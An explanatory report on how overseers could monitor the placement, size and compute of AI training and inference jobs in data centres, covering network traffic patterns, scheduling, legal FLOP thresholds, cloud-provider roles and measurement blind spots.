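# Monitoring where large AI training and inference workloads run in data-centre networks

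## How large AI jobs are spread across a data-centre network

Monitoring AI work means finding out which machines in a data centre it occupies, how large it is, and whether it trains a model or serves one to users. Cloud providers already do some of this to keep their equipment running. Regulators or foreign inspectors may want to do it to check that a developer is following a reporting rule or an agreement. The evidence comes from scheduling records, chip readings and network traffic logs, and is hard to interpret without knowing how a large job is spread across the hardware.

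AI jobs run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and this section uses "GPU" for all of them. A *job* is one training or inference program running on a set of GPUs that exchange data with one another (inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests). Its *placement* is the set of GPUs, servers, racks, switches and sites that it occupies. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B model took 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The running example here is a smaller job that uses 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers of eight.

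### From the chip to the edge of the site

Servers across the industry conventionally hold eight GPUs. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) reports this convention in machines built around chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei. Operators mount servers in racks and group the racks into pods, which they install as a unit and connect internally with a very fast local network. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a blueprint for clusters of its 2026 Rubin GPUs, puts eight servers in a rack and 72 servers in a pod. With that layout, the example job is spread as follows.

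| Level | What connects the GPUs | Speed in 2026 hardware | The 1,024-GPU job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | NVLink, a short-range link among 8 GPUs | 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU | 128 servers |
| Rack | No separate network in this design | – | 16 racks |
| Pod | 8 "leaf" switches, the lowest layer | 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 0.1 TB/s, per GPU each way | 2 pods, 16 leaf switches |
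| Cluster | "Spine" switches, which join the leaf switches | The same, if the operator installs enough of them | Up to 8 spine switches |
| Site boundary | An uplink to the outside world | The operator's choice; the management links behind it run at 400 Gb/s | Shared with every other job |

The wiring inside a pod matters to an observer because it determines which switches traffic crosses. The first GPU of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on through all eight. Engineers call each of these sets a rail. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, two GPUs on the same rail of the same pod are always one switch apart, while traffic between rails or between pods has to go through the spine. Other operators use different layouts. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes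 a ByteDance cluster of more than 2,000 eight-GPU servers in which each leaf switch serves a single rack, a spine switch joins several racks into a "minipod", and a third layer of core switches joins the minipods.

Some 2026 machines also extend the fastest zone from the server to the whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs over NVLink at the same 3 TB/s per GPU. NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s per GPU (both directions combined) for traffic leaving the rack, less than a sixth of the speed inside it. The example job would need 15 such racks.

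Data moving between machines inside the data centre is *internal traffic*, which engineers call "east-west". Data moving between the data centre and the outside world is *boundary traffic*, or "north-south". Internal traffic can be far larger. The example job's ports can push about 820 terabits per second into the internal network, whereas a handful of 400 Gb/s boundary links can carry only a couple of terabits per second. Sources use these terms differently. NVIDIA's blueprint sends storage and management traffic over what it calls the north-south network, even when the storage is in the same building. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* counts storage traffic as east-west, which is more useful to a monitor, who needs to know whether data left the site.

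### Why a model needs many GPUs, and what they send one another

Large AI jobs are split across GPUs partly because one GPU does not have enough memory. Beam, a model that the American developer Reflection AI released in 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about a terabyte. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four would barely hold the parameters, and training has to store a good deal of other data as well.

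The other reason to spread a job across many GPUs is time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use a common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token, in this case 23.4 billion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens of first-stage training, which by this rule would take roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One Rubin GPU, at its peak rate of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, would need 26 years. The 1,024 GPUs in the example would need nine and a half days, and longer in practice, since real jobs run well below peak.

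Engineers split the work in several ways, usually all at once, and each way leaves its own kind of traffic.

In *data parallelism*, each copy of the model processes different examples and computes its own gradients, which are the corrections to each parameter. The copies must combine their gradients before the next step can begin. This sends a large burst of traffic across the network at the end of each step, with little traffic of this kind in between.

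*Pipeline parallelism* splits a model's layers into stages. Each group of GPUs computes one stage and passes its results to the next group, and corrections later travel back the same way. To keep the later stages from idling, engineers feed the data through in small portions, so each step contains many modest transfers between neighbouring stages. Jiang and colleagues found that these transfers are the same size every time, while a gradient burst usually breaks up into pieces of several sizes.

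*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across GPUs, which must then exchange partial results within every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) lists what each GPU sends for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model split in all three ways: 4.4 gigabytes in the gradient exchange, 134 megabytes in a pipeline transfer and 34 megabytes in a tensor exchange. Tensor exchanges are the smallest, but they recur in every layer and computation stalls until they finish, so engineers keep them on the fastest links, inside a server or, in newer machines, a rack. Mixture-of-experts models also send each token to a few specialised sub-networks on different GPUs, so every GPU in the group may have to send data to every other.

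In a job using 1,024 GPUs, for example, the eight GPUs in each server might share each layer by tensor parallelism, eight servers might form the stages of one pipeline, and 16 copies of that pipeline might run in parallel. The servers then make a grid of 16 rows (copies) by eight columns (stages). Within a step, tensor traffic stays inside each server and never reaches a switch, while results pass between neighbouring servers in a row. At the end of each step, the 16 servers in each column combine their gradients, which for a 70-billion-parameter model come to about 2.2 gigabytes per GPU, or 2.2 terabytes over the whole job. Each GPU exchanges data over the network with at most two neighbours in its row and 15 counterparts in its column, out of 1,016 GPUs in other servers.

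Communication in production jobs is just as sparse. Work cited by He and colleagues shows that more than 99% of GPU pairs exchange no data directly, although communication takes up 30% to 50% of the time in ByteDance's training runs. In low-communication training, groups of machines work independently for many steps and synchronise only occasionally. This reduces the need for fast links, so a job can be spread across distant sites.

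### Serving a model

Users of a popular model send many unrelated inference requests, so an operator runs many copies of the model and sends each request to one of them. Unlike in training, the copies have no gradients to combine and don't need to exchange data. If the model fits in one server, the 128 servers in the example could hold 128 copies with no traffic between them.

Large models do not fit in one server, and the traffic within each inference copy resembles training traffic. DeepSeek-V3 spreads its experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites this arrangement as increasingly common. Sixteen such copies would fill the same 128 servers as the example training job, with heavy traffic within each group of eight servers but no gradient exchange between groups.

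Inference creates a second kind of internal traffic when its two stages run on separate GPUs. Reading a prompt ("prefill") keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer one token at a time ("decode") mostly strains its memory, so operators now assign them to separate groups. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this split the industry standard and lists DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. The split requires a one-way transfer of each request's key-value cache (the intermediate results the model stores for every token it has read) from the prefill servers to the decode servers.

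The amount of cache that prefill servers must send to decode servers depends on the model's design. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), engineers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured about 60 Gb/s of cache from an eight-GPU server running MiniMax-M2.5 with 32,000-token prompts. A prefill cluster of 512 GPUs would then need 3.8 terabits per second of outgoing capacity, which is why operators have kept prefill and decode in one data centre. Newer designs that store less per token reduce the rate, to under 5 Gb/s per server for MiMo-V2-Flash. *Prefill-as-a-Service* describes a system that uses such a model and sends only the longest prompts to a separate prefill cluster over ordinary Ethernet. If the practice spreads, a single inference service will regularly run across two sites.

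The server groups in this exchange also often change within minutes, whereas a training job's traffic links the same GPUs for weeks. Production records from Alibaba, cited in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), show that the least busy decode server group changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute windows. Some systems route each new turn of a conversation to whichever group has the lightest load.

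### Scheduling, packing and fragmentation

A scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes, keeps a queue of jobs and a record of free GPUs and assigns GPUs to each job. Zeng and colleagues, who built the scheduler Kant at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, report that it first checks whether the customer's quota covers the request, then whether enough GPUs are free. A training job starts only when all the GPUs it needs are available at once, because a 1,024-GPU job that needs 128 servers cannot run on 127. Independent inference copies can start one by one.

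Schedulers then choose machines close together in the network, for speed. Slurm's *Topology Guide* gives the basic method, in which the scheduler finds the lowest switch in the hierarchy with enough free machines beneath it, then fits the job as tightly as possible onto the leaf switches under that one. Kant likewise prioritises servers under one leaf switch, then under one spine switch, then under one core switch. In ByteDance's tests, spreading a group of communicating GPUs over more minipods reduced the bandwidth of gradient-style exchanges by up to 17% and that of pipeline transfers by up to 70%. Inside a single minipod, the choice of servers changed training speed by at most 0.3%.

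In the example, packing alone does not determine the placement. A pod holds 72 servers, so it can take nine complete pipelines, leaving seven for the second pod. Pipeline traffic then stays within each pod, but gradient traffic crosses between them. Alternatively, each pod can take four whole columns, or 64 servers. Gradient traffic then stays within each pod, and each pipeline crosses between pods once, between its fourth and fifth stages. He and colleagues tested both arrangements with 96 GPUs in two minipods. Keeping pipelines together was 2.3% faster than the default for a conventional model and 1.8% faster for a mixture-of-experts one, but on a second cluster the best choice varied with the model's size and the type of GPU. Their scheduler, which trades off the two kinds of traffic, sped up a production run on more than 9,600 GPUs by 10.6%.

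In the example, pipeline and gradient traffic both run between GPUs that hold the same position in their servers and are therefore on the same rail. Within a pod, that traffic goes up to a leaf switch and straight back down. An observer at the spine would see only the traffic between the two pods.

Shared clusters rarely have neat blocks of free servers. In the clusters that Zeng and colleagues describe, more than 90% of jobs use fewer than eight GPUs and together take less than 10% of GPU time, while jobs of 256 GPUs or more take over half. Small jobs leave gaps as they start and finish. In a simple case from Zhou and Wu, three servers have three, five and two GPUs free, ten in all, but a job that needs two groups of four cannot start because only one server has room for a group. This problem, called fragmentation, affects large jobs most. A cluster with three free GPUs in each of 400 servers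 has 1,200 idle GPUs but no room for any part of the example job, which needs 128 empty servers.

Operators can reduce the number of partly used servers by filling them before opening empty ones. On a cluster of 8,000 GPUs, a version of this rule in Kant cut the share of partly used servers from 8.5% to under 1%. Operators like to scatter small inference copies so that one failure does not stop the service, but they can confine these copies to a reserved zone. They can also move running jobs. When a job that held half of each of two servers ends, moving the work left on one server to the other frees a whole server. Letting small jobs overtake large ones in the queue also keeps GPUs busy, but in ZTE's tests it made jobs of 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs wait significantly longer when there was no rule for evicting the small jobs later. A monitor's list of a job's machines can go out of date, because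 the job can pause, move and resume elsewhere. Other machines in the same rack may be running other users' jobs.

### Why an overseer would care

A job's placement shows how big it is and where it runs, without anyone opening the customer's files. Seferis and Fist point out that cloud providers already know the number and type of machines a customer reserves and for how long, and already log the traffic between servers, the data entering and leaving, and the energy use. Providers do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings. The hardware and the running time are enough to calculate the most computation a job could have done. For example, 1,024 Rubin GPUs running for 30 days can do at most about 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Legal reporting thresholds depend on totals of this kind.

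However, the provider often knows only about the rental, because a customer who rents whole servers can run their own scheduler on them. Jiang and colleagues describe providers who know which machines each customer has but not how many jobs run there or which machines each job uses. A rental of 128 servers could be one training job on 1,024 GPUs or 16 unrelated jobs on 64 GPUs each. These two cases produce different traffic between the servers, even though the reservation is the same.

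## Deciding what the monitor has to find

The rule being enforced determines whether an overseer needs to know if 128 rented servers are running one large job or 16 small ones. Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP. No switch, meter or invoice in a data centre shows that number, so someone first has to translate the rule into the machines, hours, electricity and traffic that a monitor can measure.

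### The thresholds and who has to act on them

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (law as of 27 July 2026). The European Commission can change that threshold, and it can also add a model trained with less computation. When it considers such a model, it may estimate the computation from the cost, duration or energy use of the training, under the criteria reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

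California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules.

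The US government had its own threshold between October 2023 and January 2025. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), companies had to report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as defunct.

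*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest thresholds. It contains a draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require inspectors' approval for any run above 10²² FLOP. States would also have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

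None of the AI laws in force requires anyone to watch where a job runs or what traffic it produces. In the EU and California, the developer counts its own computation. Executive Order 14110 went further by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. It did not specify how a provider should recognise such a run. Only the draft treaty would put inspectors in data centres to check what the chips are doing.

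California may move towards outside checks. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which models the law covers.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Cloud providers bill by the GPU-hour, so it is a convenient unit for a threshold. An H100, the usual reference GPU, performs at most 990 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Real jobs achieve only a fraction of this peak, called their *utilisation*, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, each GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 6.9 million GPU-hours, or just under 18 days on 16,384 GPUs.

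The table repeats this calculation for the other thresholds. Its last column is for the example job's 1,024 Rubin GPUs, each about four times as fast as an H100.

| Training total | Where it applies | GPU-hours at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak | Time on 16,384 such GPUs | Time on 1,024 Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California; the revoked US order | 69 million | 177 days | 706 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 6.9 million | 18 days | 71 days |
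| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban | 690,000 | 42 hours | 7 days |
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval needed | 6,900 | 25 minutes | 1.7 hours |

Over Meta's 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, the total compute would have passed the EU threshold in the third week and ended well below California's. Reflection AI's Beam, which used roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its first stage of training, falls below the EU threshold but would violate the draft treaty's ban.

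The 40% is an assumption, and the results move with it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, assume 34%, which would raise the EU figure to 8.2 million GPU-hours. (They also estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At 34% those chips would do about 1.6 × 10²⁶, so 38,000 would be enough.)

A provider that has only billing records can calculate an upper bound on a customer's compute by assuming that the GPUs ran at full speed the whole time. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 million H100-hours. A customer that rented fewer cannot have crossed the EU threshold on that rental alone, though it may have done additional work elsewhere. If the customer rented more, the provider needs better evidence to determine whether it crossed the threshold.

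For the example job, that evidence has to include placement to check the draft treaty's limit, but probably not to check the EU threshold. At full speed, its GPUs could just pass the EU threshold in 30 days. At 40% utilisation they would do 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, so even a single job using all of them would probably stay below it. That job would still do about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty's ban applies. If the GPUs ran 16 separate jobs instead, each could do at most 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would need approval but would not be banned.

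### What goes into the count

A FLOP total also depends on which operations the law counts. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 both refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and do not specify how many bits each number has. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit can double the total for the same hardware and running time. Scher and colleagues count operations both in 16-bit equivalents and in the format actually used, then take the higher figure.

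The laws also add together computation from different stages of a model's life. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A passage in the preamble to the EU Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds the computation used to generate synthetic training data. This work looks like inference from the outside, because the developer runs a finished model and saves its output. Much of reinforcement learning looks similar, because the model has to produce many answers for the training program to score. A monitor who adds up only the jobs that look like training will therefore undercount. The total for one model may also be spread over dozens of jobs that ran months apart on different machines.

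### Rules about machines

Rules that apply to clusters are easier to check because the monitor doesn't have to estimate how much computation a job has done. Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 Gb/s, and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubin GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. Two clusters in different cities, each with half that capacity, fell outside the definition even if they worked on the same model.

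The draft treaty's definition is much wider. It covers any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (16 *H100-equivalents*) if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A single eight-GPU Rubin server has the capacity of about 32 H100s, so each of the 128 servers in the example would count as a cluster.

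Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. They also wanted training on unregistered machines to be impractically slow. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² FLOP if they ran close to peak speed. At 40% utilisation it would take 18 days.

An inspector could check most of this by counting chips and reading the labels on network equipment. The condition about working together depends on what the machines do, so checking it would require traffic records or something like them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and would be updated at least every 90 days. That would tell inspectors where to look, but the updates would be far too infrequent to catch a prohibited run, because the example job would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in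 a week.

### Three observers

Who is monitoring matters as much as what they are looking for.

| Observer | What they can see | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | GPU types and hours, power draw, traffic between its servers | The customer, about identity and purpose |
| Domestic regulator | Reports, and whatever records the law lets it demand | The developer and the cloud provider |
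| Foreign inspector | Satellite images and trade data; on site, whatever the host state allows | The host state, the operator and the makers of any measuring device |

The cloud provider has the best view of a workload because it already keeps usage, power and traffic records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, read several privacy policies, and assessed how easily customers could falsify the provider's records. Customers can hardly alter the billing data. They can change their power and traffic patterns, but this would probably reduce performance. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake. The provider also can't see what the customer does on another company's machines.

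A domestic regulator sees very little directly. In the EU and California, it relies mainly on the developer's own count. With the right legal powers, it could also demand the provider's records, and two sets of records from separate companies are harder to falsify than one.

A foreign inspector is in the weakest position. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Without any cooperation, a state can use satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These can reveal a large data centre, but energy figures give only a coarse estimate of how much computation it does. With permission, inspectors can enter the building and check its size. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably still need chips that keep activity logs to detect an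 unauthorised training run.

The inspector also has more to establish. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the task into checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that no undeclared work is running in known or hidden data centres. They conclude that technical methods, such as chip security features and devices that intercept network traffic, will likely remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

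The same traffic log is therefore stronger evidence for some people than for others. The provider recorded it on its own switches, which the customer does not control. The regulator receives a copy from a company that it can fine for lying. A foreign inspector is reading a file written by someone with a reason to falsify it.

### The case for using cloud providers

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should give cloud providers a formal role, much as they already require banks to check their customers and report suspicious payments. Few providers are large enough for frontier training, and each typically serves several AI developers. Besides keeping their customers' models secure, providers would take on three other tasks.

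As record keepers, they would retain usage data and hand it over when the law requires. The records would also help trace who was responsible after an accident or attack. Most of the data already exists, which makes this the easiest of the three.

As verifiers, providers would ask customers with very large rentals to declare what they are doing, then compare the declaration with the hardware's behaviour. Heim and colleagues describe, for example, a customer who claims to have trained several small models rather than one large one, which is the same ambiguity as in the 128-server rental. Spot checks might be enough for low-risk customers, with continuous monitoring for others. Providers cannot currently check which data or model design a customer used without looking at the customer's files.

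As enforcers, providers would refuse, slow or cut off service, for instance until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run. They already suspend accounts, so enforcement needs new legal authority more than new technology. Blocking a particular model is harder because it would require access to the customer's code or data.

The privacy objection is that records of traffic and chip use can expose confidential work even when nobody opens a file. Heim and colleagues accept that some of this data could reveal details of what a customer is processing, but reply that the scheme would cover only a handful of large companies, that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, and that providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This answers the worry about ordinary users fairly well, but does less for the covered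 companies, because theirs are the training plans that competitors and foreign governments would most like to see.

Governments do use such access. In 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. The EU's top court has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A European customer may reasonably doubt that usage records held by an American provider would stay with the provider.

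A more damaging objection is that many AI developers own their machines. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues see a similar problem in close partnerships, such as those in 2024 between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They expect the partners to have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest whistleblower schemes, licences for providers, limits on the partnerships and direct inspections by the regulator.

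Those remedies might work, but they undercut much of the reason for relying on providers, which was to spare the regulator from inspecting data centres itself. Heim and colleagues also note that the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the largest cloud companies. The proposal therefore works best for developers who rent from an independent provider and worst for many of the biggest jobs. When a firm runs its own data centre, the domestic regulator faces much the same problem as the foreign inspector, but it can enter the building without another state's consent.

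The cost of complying with a national scheme could also keep small providers out of the market. Such a scheme could push customers towards providers in countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international coordination essential. They suggest making access to advanced chips conditional on joining the scheme, but that depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chipmaking.

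### Who the customer is

A provider that knows the size of a rental also needs to know who is behind it, especially if one developer might hold several accounts. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Foreign resellers of those companies' services would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to reach the account. Providers would have had to report only those foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the order's size threshold.

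The Commerce Department's proposal, published in early 2024, required identity checks on all foreign customers, however small. Heim and colleagues report criticism that this would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American competitiveness. They favoured checking only customers with enough computing power for frontier AI, but including Americans, because a dangerous model could come from a domestic developer too.

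The department had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on training runs but left in place Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed four years earlier to make cloud companies verify foreign customers as a defence against hacking.

### What governments already record

The EU collects figures on data centres for energy policy. Heim and colleagues describe its reporting scheme, which covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so a site with around 400 H100s would qualify. Operators report installed power, energy consumption, data stored and processed, and incoming and outgoing traffic.

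This is the nearest thing to official monitoring of traffic, but it is poorly suited to finding training jobs because it covers data entering and leaving the data centre, while a training job's traffic is mostly internal. The figures also describe a whole site over a year. They could help a regulator spot a data centre that uses far more electricity than its declared work explains, but they can't show which customer or job used it.

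### Military and national-security work

Most of these rules leave out some government work. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU's energy reporting rules exempt data centres that serve only defence and civil protection. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Executive Order 14110 excluded AI components of national-security systems from its guidelines on safety testing.

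These exemptions mostly depend on a system's purpose, which a monitor cannot learn from the hardware or traffic. A defence ministry's training run uses the same GPUs as a commercial one and produces the same bursts of data. An operator would have to declare itself exempt, and a regulator would have to decide whether to accept the claim, possibly without seeing the evidence.

The draft treaty's training limits apply to governments as well as companies. Its technical body could allow exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the draft does not list military work among them. Inspectors would therefore need access to the military data centres that European law exempts.

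## Choosing where to measure

A cooperative operator already has most of the records a monitor needs, because it uses them to bill customers and find faults. These records come from the scheduler and billing system, the GPUs, the servers' network cards, the switches and the external links. No single source is enough to show where a job runs, how large it is and what it does.

### Scheduler and billing records

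A scheduler's log lists each job, the machines assigned to it, and when it started and stopped. Billing records list the customer, the type and number of GPUs, and the time. Heim and colleagues report that providers bill for on-demand machines in units of a second to an hour, and for reserved machines in units of days to months. These records take almost no extra effort to collect, and customers can hardly alter them.

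The records are most useful when a monitor can match them to particular GPUs. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, measured a Princeton University cluster of 319 GPUs for several months in 2024. Their exact list of which job ran on which GPU covered only the last ten days, and they discarded the rest of the data rather than guess.

Reservations also differed widely from real use in those ten days. Only about a fifth of the 7,399 jobs ran for between half and twice the time the user had requested. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.8% of the reserved GPU time, and the cluster's average compute use was 29%. A monitor who assumed that every GPU ran at full speed would have overestimated the computation more than threefold. This was a university cluster where 95% of jobs used one GPU, so an AI developer's cluster would probably waste less. Scheduler records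 also omit whatever customers run under their own schedulers on rented servers.

### Readings from GPUs and network cards

GPU readings show how hard the chips are working. Sheinberg and colleagues used DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software, to record each GPU's activity, memory use and data transfers every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval it allows. The monitoring used about 0.9% of one processor core and produced 1.5 gigabytes a day for each four-GPU server. At the same rate per GPU, the example job's 128 eight-GPU servers would produce about 400 gigabytes a day.

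The most common GPU utilization reading, from NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool, measures only how much of the time the GPU is running something, so an A100 using one of its 108 processing units can register as 100% busy. DCGM can report the share of units in use, which is closer to what a monitor needs to estimate FLOP.

GPU readings pass through software on the server, so anyone who controls that software can falsify them, which may include a customer who rents the whole server. Tools that trace the training program itself record more, but Jiang and colleagues cite one that slowed some jobs by 5%. They also report that customers usually don't share such data with the provider.

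Network cards count the data entering and leaving each server, and the switch port at the other end of the cable keeps its own count, but neither count shows where the data went. Meta reads the network cards' counters every five minutes on hundreds of thousands of general-purpose servers, according to *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026). It stores each reading beside the switch port's count so that engineers can tell which end is at fault. A monitor could compare the two counts to check for false readings, because a customer who altered the server's count could not alter the switch's.

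### Switch counters and flow records

Switches also count the data passing through each port. Operators have traditionally collected these counts by polling the switches at intervals over SNMP, a standard protocol. Polling uses few resources and customers have no access to the switches, but a port's total combines the traffic of every job that uses it. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) describe an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that a single project used exclusively. Even there, they could not attribute the pod switches' counts to individual jobs.

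*Flow records* solve much of this problem. A flow record logs the sender, receiver, start time, duration and size of a data transfer, but not its content. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of network management, reports that moving from polling to flow records cut the delay in collecting data from minutes to seconds.

A switch can build flow records from a sample of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In the example job, one pass of a GPU's 2.2 gigabytes of gradients fills about 540,000 packets of 4,096 bytes each. A switch that examines one packet in 10,000 would sample about 54 of them, and an estimate based on that sample would typically be off by 14%. It would sample only about three packets from a 134-megabyte pipeline transfer. Over an hour of three-second steps, it would sample about 64,000 gradient packets,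 and the typical error would fall below half a percent.

The alternative is *packet mirroring*, in which a switch sends copies of packets to a separate server. Jiang and colleagues use a common form called ERSPAN and copy only the relevant part of each packet. They report minimal effect on the training jobs, but the copies need extra network capacity and storage. At full speed, the example job's ports would send about six petabytes a minute. Keeping 128 bytes of every 4,096-byte packet would still produce about 26 terabits per second at peak, so a monitor would have to filter or sample the packets.

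The network's design affects how easily a monitor can measure a job's traffic. Many AI clusters use RoCE, a method of sending data directly between the memories of different machines over Ethernet. Standard packet-inspection tools can often capture this traffic because it travels inside ordinary internet packets, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). The measured volume will be larger than the data the job exchanged, often by a few percent, because it includes packet headers and any data sent again.

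Newer networks also split each transfer across several routes. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each network card connects to four separate networks, called planes, and spreads its packets among them. Records from one plane would cover only roughly a quarter of each transfer, so a monitor needs records from all four to measure its full size.

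### Boundary links

Providers meter boundary traffic and sometimes charge for it. The volumes are small enough to monitor cheaply. nacicankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a large model would generate about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in a message of about 250 bytes, most of which is formatting, so the total would be 0.77 Gb/s, which an ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle. By the same estimate, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s.

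The links at a site's boundary are the obvious place to look for a job that spans two sites, since its traffic has to cross them. They show almost nothing about where a job runs within a site. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world, so from the boundary it could look much like an idle cluster.

### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

A monitor can record only the traffic that crosses the links it covers. If it covers only the links between pods, it will miss traffic within a pod, including within a single rack or server. This is the main weakness of network monitoring, and faster hardware is making it worse by letting more GPUs work together without using the wider network.

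Monitoring only the switches outside a server can miss a job that runs entirely within it. Sheinberg and colleagues found a neuroscience job on four GPUs in one server that repeated the same communication pattern every 17 minutes, with bursts about once a minute. None of that traffic needed to reach a switch outside the server.

A monitor can also miss larger jobs. At 40% utilisation, the 72 GPUs in one copper-wired Vera Rubin rack would do 10²² FLOP in about a day, enough to need approval under the draft treaty. A pod of 72 Rubin servers has 576 GPUs, which would pass the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in less than two weeks. A monitor placed between pods would record none of the traffic among these GPUs.

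Google's pods are far larger, and some hold more than 9,000 of its own AI chips (TPUs). nacicankaya warns that a frontier training run could finish without any of its traffic crossing a monitor placed between such pods. If each chip were only as fast as an H100 at 40% utilisation, 9,000 of them would pass the EU threshold in about a month.

Moving the monitor closer to the GPUs reduces the blind spot but adds links to cover. For the example job, also covering the leaf switches would add the pipeline and gradient traffic within each pod to what the spine captures, but not the tensor traffic inside the servers. Copper links are harder still to monitor, because a monitor cannot split off part of a copper signal as it can with the light in an optical fibre. nacicankaya expects that monitoring them will require help from the makers of switches or signal-boosting chips.

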